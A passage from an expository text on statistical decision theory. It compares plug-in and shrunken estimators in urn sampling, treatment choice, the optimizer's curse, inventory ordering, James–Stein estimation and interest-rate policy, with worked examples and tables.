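Sometimes an estimate only needs to be close enough. An opinion pollster, for example, might promise to be within 5 percentage points. The loss is then 0 for an estimate within 0.05 of the truth and 1 otherwise, so the expected loss is the probability of missing by more than 0.05. The results below are for fifty draws and λ = 0.9.

| True share | Counts within tolerance, plug-in | Chance of missing | Counts within tolerance, shrunken | Chance of missing |
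|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 to 7 | 0.23 | 0 to 5 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 18 to 22 | 0.47 | 17 to 22 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 23 to 27 | 0.48 | 23 to 27 | 0.48 |

Shrinking doesn't help in the evenly mixed urn (θ = ½), where it helped most under squared error. It moves every guess closer to ½, but brings no additional guess within the tolerance. At θ = 0.4, it brings the guess from a count of 17 within the tolerance, which lowers the chance of missing by 8 percentage points. Shrinking therefore does no harm at θ = ½ under any loss that rises with distance from the truth, but its gain isn't always largest there.

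The zero also depends on the exact tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.055 instead of 0.05, counts of 22 and 28 become acceptable for the shrunken rule but not for the plug-in rule. At θ = ½ the shrunken rule's chance of missing then drops to 0.32, while the plug-in rule's stays at 0.48. Because each rule has a finite number of possible guesses, its chance of missing changes in jumps as the tolerance changes, so a comparison at one tolerance is a poor guide to the comparison at another.

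*Bayes-suggested solutions in binomial estimation* (1971), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, treats the problem as fixed-precision estimation and looks for good rules among the Bayes rules for symmetric beta priors. Within that class, the minimax rule is the Bayes rule for the uniform prior.

When a guess wins only if it is within 0.05 of the true share of black balls, the best guess is the centre of the 0.1-wide window that holds the most posterior probability. This rule differs from Laplace's because the loss is different. After 5 black balls in a sample of 50, the best guess is 0.107. After none in 50, it is 0.05, because half the window around a guess of 0 would cover negative shares, which are impossible. Laplace's guess for that sample is 0.019.

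Here is how one person, with one uniform prior and one sample of 5 black balls in 50, would guess under each loss.

| Loss | What to report | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Posterior mean | 0.115 |
| Logarithmic, truth supplies the weights | Posterior mean | 0.115 |
| Absolute error | Posterior median | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic, guess supplies the weights | Average log odds, converted back to a share | 0.108 |
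| Miss by more than 0.05 | Centre of the best window | 0.107 |
| Squared error divided by θ(1 − θ) | Sample share | 0.100 |

The beliefs and the evidence are the same in every row, but the amount of shrinkage ranges from none to the full Laplace adjustment. An analyst who publishes only a point estimate has therefore chosen a loss function for everyone who uses it.

### Decisions with a threshold

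Many decisions do not require a numerical guess. Suppose someone has to decide whether to adopt a new procedure with an unknown success rate θ, and should adopt it if θ exceeds ½. Shrinking the estimate toward ½ never changes the action, because the estimate stays on the same side of ½. The shrunken and plug-in rules therefore have the same expected payoff at every θ and for every λ above 0.

Suppose the existing procedure succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so that the new one is worth adopting only if θ exceeds 0.7. With fifty trials, the plug-in rule adopts after 36 or more successes. With λ = 0.9, the shrunken estimate is 0.698 after 36 successes, just below the threshold, and 0.716 after 37. The two rules give different decisions only when there are exactly 36 successes.

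Shrinking in effect raises the cutoff for the sample share from 0.7 to 0.722, because λ(r/n) + (1 − λ)/2 exceeds 0.7 exactly when r/n exceeds 0.722. Whether the higher cutoff helps depends on whether the true rate is above or below 0.7. The true rate's distance from ½ no longer matters in itself.

Suppose the payoff is the success rate of the procedure the person uses. If θ = 0.65, adopting is a mistake that lowers the payoff by 0.05. A count of 36 has a probability of 0.071, so the higher threshold reduces expected regret by 0.0036. If θ = 0.75, refusing is the mistake, and it also lowers the payoff by 0.05. A count of 36 then has a probability of 0.111, so the higher threshold increases expected regret by 0.0056.

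At θ = 0.75, the shrunken rule gives a better estimate but a worse decision. This share is inside the break-even interval for squared error, so shrinking reduces the error. But part of that reduction comes from lowering estimates that were too high, and those estimates would have led to the right action anyway. At θ = 0.1, shrinking makes the estimate much worse but doesn't change the decision, because 36 successes would almost never occur.

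The largest regret over all true rates is about 0.013 for the plug-in rule and 0.018 for the shrunken rule. A λ that reduces the worst-case loss in estimating the rate can therefore increase the worst-case regret of a decision based on that estimate.

### Picking the treatment with the better average

A doctor choosing between two treatments after a trial only needs to know which has the higher success rate. The empirical success rule picks the treatment with the higher average outcome in the trial. If both groups have the same number of patients, shrinking both averages toward ½ by the same λ leaves their order unchanged, so the rule picks the same treatment with or without shrinkage.

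The economist Jörg Stoye proved in 2009 that this rule minimizes maximum regret when the groups are equal, the doctor has no prior knowledge of the success rates, and ties are broken at random. Opocher describes a similar large-sample result by Hirano and Porter, that adopting the treatment whenever the estimated difference between treatments is positive is minimax under symmetric regret if the estimate is efficient and approximately normal.

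Regret here is the chance of picking the worse treatment times the difference between the two success rates. It is largest when the difference is intermediate, because a mistake lowers the success rate only slightly when the treatments are nearly equal and is unlikely when they are very different.

Manski compares the empirical success rule with a conventional one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, in a trial with 145 patients on each treatment. Maximum regret is 0.01 for the rule and 0.05 for the test. The test does worst when the new treatment's success rate is about 0.08 higher than the old one's, because it then fails to recommend the new treatment about 60 per cent of the time, leaving patients on the inferior one.

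Researchers have not fully worked out the minimax-regret rule for more than two treatments, or for unequal groups in a fixed design. Manski reports upper limits on the empirical success rule's regret. For K treatments with n patients each and outcomes between 0 and 1, maximum regret cannot exceed √(ln K/n), which is 0.13 for ten treatments with 145 patients each. The true maximum may be far lower. With two treatments, the tighter of the two available limits is 0.036, while the true maximum is 0.01.

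### When one mistake is worse than another

The empirical success rule treats wrongly adopting a new treatment and wrongly rejecting it as equally bad per unit of lost welfare. Some planners would disagree, for instance because patients blame them more for harm than for missed benefits. In work reviewed by Opocher, Aleksey Tetenov multiplies the regret from wrongful adoption by a weight K and minimizes the larger of the two maximum regrets.

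With a normally distributed estimate, the best rule is to adopt if the estimated advantage exceeds T standard errors, where T rises with K, the weight on wrongful adoption relative to wrongful rejection. Equal weights give T = 0, which is the plug-in rule. For a planner who considers wrongful adoption twice as bad, T is about a quarter. Opocher reports that the conventional 5 per cent test corresponds to a K of about 102, and a 1 per cent test to about 970.

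Few people who use a 5 per cent test would say that harm from a bad treatment matters a hundred times as much as an equal loss from missing a good one. They may have other reasons for caution, such as a belief that most new treatments fail, but a prior would express such reasons more directly. Shrinking the estimated advantage toward zero would not reproduce the test, because a positive estimate would stay positive. To reproduce it, the planner has to move the threshold or shrink toward a negative value.

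Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, change the loss in another way, by squaring regret before averaging it over samples. The average of squared regret equals the square of average regret plus the variance of regret, so the planner now also dislikes decision rules whose regret varies widely from sample to sample.

Their motivating example is a sample with 100 successes and 99 failures. Each success scores +1, each failure scores −1, and leaving everyone untreated scores 0. The empirical success rule treats the entire population, but it would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. Their minimax rule treats 54 per cent of the population in the first case and 46 per cent in the second.

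Squaring regret can favor splitting the population between treatment and no treatment. Suppose the treatment either raises or lowers welfare by 1, and the evidence is evenly balanced. Treating everyone or no one gives a regret of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so average squared regret is ½. Treating half the population always gives a regret of ½, so average squared regret is ¼. Average regret is ½ under all three choices, so a planner who does not square regret has no reason to split.

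In the normal case, the fraction to treat is

exp(2.46t)/[1 + exp(2.46t)],

where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. At t = 0 it is one half, at t = 1 it is 92 per cent, and at 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided 5 per cent test, it is 98 per cent. This logistic curve replaces the plug-in rule's jump from nobody to everybody.

Kitagawa and colleagues simulate a single observation, with a standard deviation of 1, of a treatment whose true effect is 1. The plug-in rule rejects the treatment 16 per cent of the time, losing its whole benefit. The smoother logistic rule has a regret above 0.95 only 1.4 per cent of the time. Its average regret is higher than the plug-in rule's, at 0.21 compared with 0.16, but its average squared regret is lower, at 0.11 compared with 0.16. Which rule is better depends on whether the planner minds variability enough to accept higher average regret.

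To carry out a fractional rule, policymakers would have to assign a treatment at random across a whole population, and Opocher doubts that many would do so. Kitagawa and colleagues also suggest reading the fraction as a measure of the strength of the evidence. That use avoids random assignment but leaves the planner without a decision.

### Options with unequal samples

Shrinking can change the choice when some options have more data than others. Suppose option A has succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and option B in 60 of 100. The plug-in rule chooses A, at 0.70 against 0.60. Multiplying both distances from ½ by the same λ would not change the order, even though A's share is much noisier. Adding the same number of imaginary draws to each option accounts for this difference in noise.

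With m imaginary draws, half of them successes, an option with r successes in n trials has an estimate of

½ + (r − n/2)/(n + m).

For A this is ½ + 2/(10 + m), and for B it is ½ + 10/(100 + m). They are equal when 2(100 + m) = 10(10 + m), which gives m = 12.5.

| Imaginary draws | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 | A |
| 2 (Laplace) | 0.667 | 0.598 | A |
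| 12.5 | 0.589 | 0.589 | Tie |
| 20 | 0.567 | 0.583 | B |

The choice depends on how much success rates vary between options of this kind. A symmetric beta prior worth 12.5 imaginary draws has a standard deviation of 0.136, which puts most options' success rates between about 0.36 and 0.64. B is the better choice for someone who thinks the rates are more tightly clustered than that, and A is better if they think the rates are more spread out. Ten trials of A cannot show how much rates vary between options, but records of similar options might.

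When a fair coin decides each patient's treatment, so that group sizes vary by chance, Stoye's minimax-regret rule makes the same choice as extreme shrinking. It picks the treatment with the larger value of n × (average − ½), which is the number of successes minus half the number of patients. The formula above ranks treatments by this same quantity as m grows without limit.

In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) use an example from Stoye's article to show how strange the result can be. One treatment succeeds in 99 of 100 patients and the other in 550 of 1,000. The scores are 49 and 50, so the rule picks the treatment that succeeded in 55 per cent of patients. Shrinking would produce this choice only with more than 44,000 imaginary draws.

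Lim and Park prove that, with 1,100 patients, every least favourable prior for this problem confines the true difference between treatments to about 0.023 in either direction. The difference estimated from the data is 0.44, with a standard error of 0.019. Nobody who saw these results would still believe the prior, and Lim and Park conclude that a decision-maker who saw them would abandon the rule.

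The example is weaker than it looks, because assigning 1,100 patients by coin toss will almost never split them 100 to 1,000. Absurd advice in that case barely affects a rule's expected performance. But the problem can occur in ordinary trials when both success rates are close to 0 or 1, as Lim and Park find in simulations with 1,000 patients. Suppose one treatment succeeds in 500 of 510 patients and the other in 488 of 490. The scores are 245 and 243, and the first is higher because 20 more patients happened to receive that treatment. The rule therefore picks the first treatment, although the second has the higher success rate and the difference would be significant in a conventional test.

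Opocher also describes a less drastic use of shrinking, by Ishihara and Kurisu, for planners who choose a treatment separately for several groups of people. Their method pulls each group's estimated effect toward the average effect over all groups. If effects differ moderately between groups, this can give a lower maximum regret than either using each group's own estimate or giving every group the same treatment. Because the average can lie on either side of zero, shrinking toward it can reverse the decision for a small group with a noisy result.

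### The optimizer's curse

Even when shrinking the estimates doesn't change the choice, it changes what the chooser expects to get. Suppose a player draws fifty balls from each of two evenly mixed urns. Each sample share is right on average, but the highest estimate tends to have a lucky error, and here the higher share averages 0.540. A player who picks that urn and believes its share will be disappointed by 0.040 on average.

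Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased before the selection. In their example, the estimates of three options have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three options are worth 0, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

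The disappointment falls as the true values move apart, because the best option is then chosen more often. The original article understated how much disappointment remains. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the corrected figures.

| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment | Figure in the 2006 article |
|---|---|---|---|
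| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With a gap of 1, the decision-maker picks the best option nearly three times in four, but should still expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by more than half a standard deviation.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the curse is an error in the forecast and that the decision may still be good. In the two-urn example, the urns are identical, so no other choice could have done better. A reader of the post compares the curse to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder is likely to have underestimated the cost.

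*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two problems with an identity. Suppose two treatments are truly worth 10 and 9, and an experiment estimates them at 9.5 and 11. The experimenter picks the second, whose estimate is 2 above its true value and 1 above the true value of the better treatment. The difference between these errors, 1, is the regret from picking the wrong treatment. Regret depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks, so correcting the winner's estimate afterwards cannot reduce it.

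Based on their simulations, they recommend the plain plug-in comparison for keeping regret low. For predicting how the winner will perform, they recommend cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose and to evaluate. The exception is when the treatments differ by a lot, because the uncorrected estimate then does well. They also warn that corrections add variance. A corrected estimate may therefore be too noisy for a company to tell whether the winner justifies the cost of replacing its current version.

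That last decision has a threshold, so an inflated estimate can cause a mistake as well as disappointment, even if the company has picked the right winner.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values, compute the posterior, and rank the options by their posterior means. The posterior mean is the average true value among all the cases that would have produced the same data. Since the choice depends only on the data, selecting an option does not change that average. If the prior is right, the chosen option's true value therefore equals its posterior mean on average, however many options there were.

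An example with two urns shows how exactly shrinkage corrects the estimate and how much the correction depends on the prior. Each urn's share of black balls is drawn independently from a uniform distribution. If the player draws fifty balls from each urn and picks the one that yields more black balls, the chosen urn's true share averages 0.663.

| Estimate for the chosen urn | Average estimate | Average error |
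|---|---|---|
| Sample share | 0.670 | +0.007 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.663 | 0 |
| Shrunken, λ = 0.9 | 0.653 | −0.010 |

All three players pick the same urn. Laplace's rule removes the bias completely because its two imaginary draws match how the urns were generated. The player using λ = 0.9 shrinks too much, and that player's average pleasant surprise is larger than the plug-in player's average disappointment.

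Shrinkage also corrects the overestimate only on average over the prior. If both urns are evenly mixed, Laplace's estimate for the chosen one averages 0.538, hardly better than the sample share's 0.540. Only a player with a strong prior belief that urns are near ½ would have shrunk the estimate enough for that pair.

When options have different sample sizes, shrinkage can improve the choice as well as the forecast. Take ten options with 10 trials each and ten with 100 trials each, all with a true success rate of ½. The highest sample share will come from one of the small samples more than nine times in ten, because small samples vary more. When some options really are better, this noise pushes small samples above good options with more trials. Ranking by posterior means lowers high shares from small samples more than those from large ones, as in the choice between 7 of 10 and 60 of 100.

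A decision-maker with many past experiments can estimate the prior from their results. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do this at Meta, which uses the same experiments to select treatments and to measure their effects. They caution that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, arguably more so after selection, and give each experiment its own shrinkage factor to limit the damage from a poor prior. Someone choosing among a few unfamiliar options has no such record and must decide how much to shrink by judging how good such options usually are.

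## Problems where an adjusted rule beats the plug-in everywhere

In the urn problem, no fixed weight below 1 dominates the plug-in rule, because the plug-in guess is always exactly right for an urn of a single colour. In other problems, the plug-in guess is not always exactly right for any true value, and an adjusted rule can then do better whatever the true value is. The right adjustment does not always shrink the estimate toward a midpoint.

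### When the urn cannot be lopsided

With fifty draws and λ = 0.9, the break-even interval runs from 0.238 to 0.762. If a player knows that θ is between 0.3 and 0.7, the shrunken rule therefore has a lower expected loss than the sample share at every possible θ.

A player who knows that θ is at least 0.3 would not guess 0.2 after drawing 10 black balls, so this comparison is too easy on the shrunken rule. The obvious plug-in guess for such a player is the sample share cut off at 0.3 and 0.7, and the shrunken rule does not dominate it. At θ = 0.3, the cut-off share has an expected loss of 0.0022, against 0.0038 for the shrunken rule, because every sample with 15 or fewer black balls gives the correct guess. At θ = ½, the shrunken rule still has the lower expected loss, 0.0041 against 0.0050.

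Perron uses the cut-off share as the benchmark and finds rules that dominate it in *Improving on the MLE of p for a Binomial(n,p)*. One example of a restricted range is a survey method that protects respondents' privacy. Each respondent privately uses a random device that selects one of two questions. With probability P, the question is whether they belong to a sensitive group; otherwise, it is whether they do not. The interviewer hears only yes or no. If P is 0.6, the probability of a yes must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the size of the group.

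The cut-off share is inadmissible because its extreme guesses are exactly on the bounds. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and the player moves both extreme guesses inward by a small amount ε. If θ is 0.4, samples that used to give a perfect guess now give a loss of ε². But some samples from this urn are mostly black and lead to a guess of 0.6. For those, the error falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − ε, which reduces the loss by about 0.4ε. For small enough ε, the reduction is larger than the increase. This argument fails for the unrestricted urn, because an all-white urn produces only all-white samples, so no reduction offsets the ε².

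The expected losses for ten draws show how much there is to gain. By symmetry, they are the same for 1 − θ.

| Rule | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.55 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample share | 0.0250 | 0.0248 | 0.0240 |
| Share cut off at 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.0075 | 0.0077 | 0.0087 |
| Share cut off at 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.0019 | 0.0032 | 0.0073 |
| Posterior mean if θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 | 0.0070 |
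| Always ½ | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |

Most of the improvement over the raw sample share comes from using the bounds at all. The third and fourth rules dominate the cut-off share, and the fourth is also admissible because it is a Bayes rule. Its estimates are 0.54 after six black balls and 0.57 after seven.

Perron proves that if the range is narrow enough, every rule that pulls the cut-off share toward ½ dominates it, provided the rule treats the colours alike and never lowers its guess when the number of black balls rises. With ten draws, the range has to lie within about 0.418 to 0.582. At the edge of that range, a quarter of the samples that are not evenly split have a majority of the wrong colour. Even always guessing ½ beats the cut-off share at every θ in such a range.

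More draws reduce the advantage. Perron also tests a Bayes rule whose prior weights are proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)] between 0.4 and 0.6. It dominates the cut-off share with ten draws. With 25 it no longer does, because it does worse near the bounds, although it does much better near ½. With 1,000 draws, the rules that still dominate make no perceptible difference, because a sample from an urn with θ = 0.4 almost never has a majority of black balls.

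All these guarantees depend on the bounds being right. If θ is 0.2, a player who believes it is at least 0.4 will overestimate it by at least 0.2, however many balls they draw.

### Ordering stock when demand is uncertain

A shop buys x units at a cost of c each before it knows demand, sells as many as customers want at a price of p, and throws away the rest. Economists call this the newsvendor problem. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with mean θ, so that the probability that demand exceeds t is exp(−t/θ). Expected sales are θ[1 − exp(−x/θ)], and expected profit is

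pθ[1 − exp(−x/θ)] − cx.

At an order of x units, one more unit sells with probability exp(−x/θ), so the shop should add units until p exp(−x/θ) equals c. The best order is therefore θ ln(p/c). A shop that does not know θ can plug in the mean demand from n earlier periods and order ln(p/c) times that mean.

Shanthikumar and Liyanage (2005) showed that a different multiple earns more. In *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics*, they treat the order itself as a function of the data and choose that function by its expected profit. Let the order be z times the sample mean. The probability of selling the last unit now has to be averaged over samples as well as over demand. Each past demand divided by θ has a standard exponential distribution, and the average of exp(−zD/(nθ)) over one such demand D is n/(n + z). The n demands are independent, so the averages multiply,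 and expected profit is

θ{p[1 − (n/(n + z))ⁿ] − cz}.

Setting the slope with respect to z to zero gives p[n/(n + z)]ⁿ⁺¹ = c, and solving for z gives

z = n[(p/c)^(1/(n+1)) − 1].

The unknown mean θ only multiplies the whole expression, so the same z is best at every θ. The plug-in multiple, ln(p/c), differs from this z unless the price happens to make them equal, so the shop earns less with it at every θ. The shop can calculate the ideal multiple in advance, unlike the ideal weight in the urn problem, which depended on the unknown share.

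| Price ÷ cost | Plug-in multiple | Best multiple, n = 10 | Added profit, n = 10 | Best multiple, n = 4 | Added profit, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.8% | 0.149 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.650 | 0.3% | 0.595 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.33 | under 0.01% | 2.34 | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 3.91 | 4.27 | 0.1% | 4.75 | 0.6% |

The correction lowers the order when the margin is thin and raises it when the margin is wide. With ten past periods, it switches from lowering to raising when the price is about 7.9 times the cost. The shop should guard against a sample that overstates demand if an unsold unit costs nearly as much as a sale brings in, and against one that understates demand if a missed sale costs many times as much as an unsold unit.

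No single estimate of mean demand would lead the shop to the right order at every price. With ten periods of data, a plug-in shop would place the best order if it multiplied the sample mean by 0.94 when the price is twice the cost, by 1.01 when it is ten times the cost, and by 1.09 when it is fifty times the cost. A forecaster who reports one number to the buying department therefore needs to know the margin to make the correction in advance.

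The gains are certain, but they are small unless observations are few and margins are thin. They also depend on demand following an exponential distribution. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023), a study of bias in decisions based on data, includes tests in which demand fits no standard model exactly. An exponential model led to significantly larger errors than a normal one when demand was close to normal, but the normal model was not significantly worse when demand was close to exponential. A shop that assumes the wrong distribution could easily lose more than it would gain from the better multiple.

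### Three or more means at once

Suppose someone has one noisy observation of each of k unrelated quantities, with independent normal errors of variance σ², and wants to estimate all k true means. The loss is the total squared error. The plug-in rule reports each observation as it is, for an expected loss of kσ². Charles Stein proved in 1956 that another rule does better for every possible set of means if k is at least three. In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula, which estimates each mean as

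[1 − (k − 2)σ²/S] × its observation, where S is the sum of all k squared observations.

With a single mean, estimating the ideal multiplier from one squared observation led to an infinite expected error. The James–Stein formula estimates a common multiplier from all the observations together. The sum of their squares is near zero much less often than a single square, so the estimated multiplier is far more reliable. Rasmusen describes the formula as combining the ideal multiplier with a second effect, in which overestimates of some means cancel underestimates of others.

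To see why the total loss always falls, write each guess as its observation minus a times that observation divided by S. This changes the total squared error by a²/S, minus 2a times the sum of (observation − mean) × observation/S. A result for normal errors, known as Stein's identity, says that (observation − mean) times any smooth function averages σ² times the average slope of that function. The slope of observation/S is 1/S − 2 × observation²/S². Adding up the k slopes gives k/S − 2/S, or (k − 2)/S. The expected total loss is therefore

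kσ² − a[2(k − 2)σ² − a] × average of 1/S.

Any value of a between 0 and 2(k − 2)σ² reduces the loss, and a = (k − 2)σ² reduces it most. The true means affect the size of the reduction only through the average of 1/S, which is always positive, so the loss falls whatever the true means are. With two means, k − 2 is zero, so the best a is zero and the formula leaves the observations unchanged.

If σ² is 1 and all the means are zero, the adjusted rule has an expected total loss of 2 however many means there are. The plug-in rule has an expected total loss of 3 with three means and 10 with ten. If there are three means and each is 3, the adjusted rule's expected total loss is about 2.96, which is only about 1 per cent lower than the plug-in rule's. As in the urn problem, the target can be any fixed point, but the reduction is large only if the true means are close to it.

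The guarantee covers only the total. Take ten means, one equal to 4 and the others all zero:

| Mean | Plug-in: expected loss | James–Stein: expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The one at 4 | 1 | 2.90 |
| Each of the nine at 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Total | 10 | 7.17 |

Because the nine ordinary means keep S small, the formula shrinks the estimate of the exceptional mean far too much. Someone who cares only about that mean would do much better using its own observation. Minimizing the total loss is right for someone who bears all ten losses, such as an insurer setting premiums for ten regions, but customers in the exceptional region might object to their premiums.

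The best-known illustration is Bradley Efron and Carl Morris's baseball example, which *Stein's paradox and batting averages* (Perreault, 2018) uses to explain the result. Efron and Morris used 18 major-league players' averages after their first 45 times at bat in 1970 to predict their averages over the rest of the season. They shrank each average toward the players' overall average of 0.265 instead of toward zero. Estimating the target from the data replaces k − 2 with k − 3 in the formula, so the method needs at least four means. For these data the multiplier was 0.212, which moves each player's average nearly four fifths of the way to 0.265. This is like adding about 167 imaginary times at bat, with an average of 0.265, to each player's 45 real ones.

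| Player | First 45 at bats | James–Stein | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| Frank Robinson | 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| Ellie Rodriguez | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.226 |
| Thurman Munson | 0.178 | 0.247 | 0.316 |

The total squared error over all 18 players was 0.077 for the early averages and 0.022 for the shrunken ones, a reduction by a factor of 3.5. Shrinking improved the predictions for 16 of the 18. Rodriguez was one of the two exceptions. Shrinking barely improved the prediction for Clemente, the best hitter of the group, replacing an overestimate of 0.054 with an underestimate of 0.052.

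A batting average is a share of successes, like the share of black balls in a sample, and for shares the exact guarantee does not hold. Suppose some rival rule for estimating the shares in several urns does at least as well as the plug-in rule everywhere. If one urn is all white, the plug-in rule has no loss on it, so the rival can do better only on the others. Repeating this argument one urn at a time shows that the rival must match the plug-in rule whenever any urn yields a sample of one colour. For the remaining samples, prior weights of 1/[θ(1 − θ)] on each urn's share θ make the sample shares the unique best estimates, just as they do for a single urn. The plug-in rule is therefore admissible for any number of urns. Efron and Morris relied on a normal approximation, which is reasonable for players who all hit between 0.2 and 0.35, and on the similar abilities of major-league players.

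Whether shrinkage improves on the plug-in rule in a decision problem depends on the actions available. According to *From Estimation to Optimization via Shrinkage* (2017), which considers only rules that estimate first and then optimize, shrinking the estimates toward an arbitrary point gives a lower expected loss at every true value in a class of quadratic problems without constraints, but the plug-in rule is admissible when there are constraints. In *Admissibility of solution estimators for stochastic optimization*, Basu, Nguyen and Sun (2019) allow any rule that turns data into an action. They prove that the plug-in rule is admissible with any number of unknown means if the payoff is linear in the action and the set of possible actions is closed and bounded. Choosing the fastest delivery route from estimated travel times is one such problem.

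For quadratic losses, Basu and colleagues show that putting an upper and a lower limit on each action makes the plug-in rule admissible again with three or four unknown means. They suspect the same is true with five or more but could not prove it. They prove that the rule is admissible for any number of means when the actions must lie within a ball instead of a box.

This is consistent with the survey example, where the plug-in rule was inadmissible because limits on the unknown share gave the player extra information. In the work of Basu and colleagues, only the actions have limits, and the means can be anything. If a mean lies far outside the range of possible actions, the plug-in rule almost always picks the nearest limit, which is the best action available, so another rule can improve on it very little there.

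### Acting through an estimated effect

A policymaker often knows the desired change in an outcome, y, but has to estimate β, the effect of each unit of action. The loss from taking action a is (βa − y)². Someone who knew β would choose y/β, so the plug-in action is y/β̂, where β̂ is the estimate of β.

If β̂ has a normal error, the plug-in action has an infinite expected loss at every β except zero. Its loss is y²(β − β̂)²/β̂², which is huge when the estimate is close to zero. Halving the estimate's distance from zero roughly quadruples this loss but only halves the probability of an estimate that close, so ranges of estimates nearer to zero add ever larger amounts to the expected loss. Doing nothing always has a loss of y², so even that rule dominates the plug-in rule, and the two tie only if β is zero.

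Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 percentage points. It estimates that each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.25. The plug-in rule raises the rate by 4 points. If the estimate were 0.05, the rule would raise it by 40 points. When the true effect is 0.5, about 2 per cent of estimates fall within 0.05 of zero.

A Bayesian averages the loss over the posterior distribution of β. If this has mean m and standard deviation s, the average of β² is m² + s², so the average loss is

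a²(m² + s²) − 2aym + y².

This is smallest at

a = ym/(m² + s²).

With a flat prior, m is the estimate and s is its standard error, so the central bank in the example raises the rate by 3.2 points. With an estimate of 0.05, the bank would have raised it by 1.5 points. The action is at most y/(2s) for any estimate, so the rule has finite expected loss at every β and dominates the plug-in.

| Estimate ÷ standard error | Bayes action as a share of plug-in action |
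|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 96% |

A Bayesian can plug in the posterior mean in the guessing problem under squared error, but not here. The action ym/(m² + s²) equals y divided by m + s²/m, so the estimate that gives this action when plugged in is larger than the posterior mean. Shrinking the estimated effect toward zero would make matters worse by increasing the action. The policymaker should instead shrink the action, because its size multiplies the uncertainty about the effect.

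The plug-in rule's infinite expected loss exaggerates its practical disadvantage when the effect is well measured. If β is ten standard errors from zero, a normal estimate is practically never close to zero. Without the rare estimates that are, the expected loss is about 0.0110y² for the plug-in rule and 0.0102y² for the Bayes rule with a flat prior, a reduction of 7 per cent.

### Choosing a path for interest rates

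Kitagawa and Martinalli extend this problem to a central bank that chooses interest rates for eight quarters to keep output and inflation near their targets. The economist William Brainard analysed the single-action case in 1967. With several actions, the expected loss for a path a is a′Ha + 2a′g plus a constant, where the matrix H and the vector g depend on how the economy responds to interest rates. The plug-in path is −H⁻¹g, with H and g calculated from the point estimates. The Bayes path uses the same formula with the posterior means of H and g. With a single action, H is β² and g is −βy, so the Bayes formula becomes ym/(m² + s²).

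The paper covers two ways to carry out a policy. In the contemporaneous regime, the central bank surprises the public every quarter. In the forward guidance regime, it announces a path in advance, and in the paper's application it can control the expected rate at only three dates. The paper applies both regimes to the United States at the start of 2006, when the last observed interest rate was about 4 per cent.

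In the contemporaneous regime, the plug-in path reaches 15.2 per cent in the second quarter, falls for three quarters and then climbs to 16.2 per cent in the seventh. The Bayes path also starts with a sharp increase but is smoother and more moderate. Kitagawa and Martinalli explain that the plug-in rule uses any direction in which policy appears effective, however imprecise the estimates. In the forward guidance regime, the plug-in path brings the rate below 3 per cent from the fourth quarter on, while the Bayes path still tightens policy. Neither contemporaneous path is realistic, since changes this large would be unlikely to keep surprising the public. Adding a large enough penalty for abrupt changes makes the two paths nearly identical.

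Their theoretical argument for domination uses a large-sample approximation in which the true parameters approach a fixed point at the same rate as the sampling error shrinks. In the limit, the plug-in path behaves like a single normal observation whose mean is the best path, and regret is a quadratic function of the error. This is the problem of estimating several means at once, so with three or more actions a James–Stein rule has a lower expected loss than the plug-in rule at every value of the limiting mean. The rule pulls the plug-in path toward a reference path, such as leaving the interest rate unchanged.

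The argument does not prove that any usable rule beats the plug-in rule at every parameter value in a sample of realistic size. The limiting problem treats the error variances and the matrix H as known, while a central bank has to estimate both. Kitagawa and Martinalli describe the full conditions for a formal result about usable rules as ongoing work. They suggest truncating the plug-in rule because expected losses need not converge even when the distributions of the paths do. With a single action, the plug-in rule's expected loss was infinite because the rule divides by an estimate that can be tiny, and the approximation removes that division. The advantage also remains in the limit only if the best path coincides with the reference path at the fixed point. Otherwise, the two rules become equivalent as the sample grows.

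Their simulations test finite samples more directly. They drew 5,000 sets of parameter values from the posterior distribution for the US data and simulated 400 sets of estimates for each. They compared the plug-in rule with a Bayes rule and with a James–Stein rule using the standard amount of shrinkage.

| Regime and rule | Share of parameter draws where it beats the plug-in | Median ratio of plug-in regret to the rule's regret |
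|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneous, Bayes | over 99.9% | 7.92 |
| Contemporaneous, James–Stein | 98.9% | 1.32 |
| Forward guidance, Bayes | 95.1% | 2.99 |
| Forward guidance, James–Stein | 72.8% | 1.09 |

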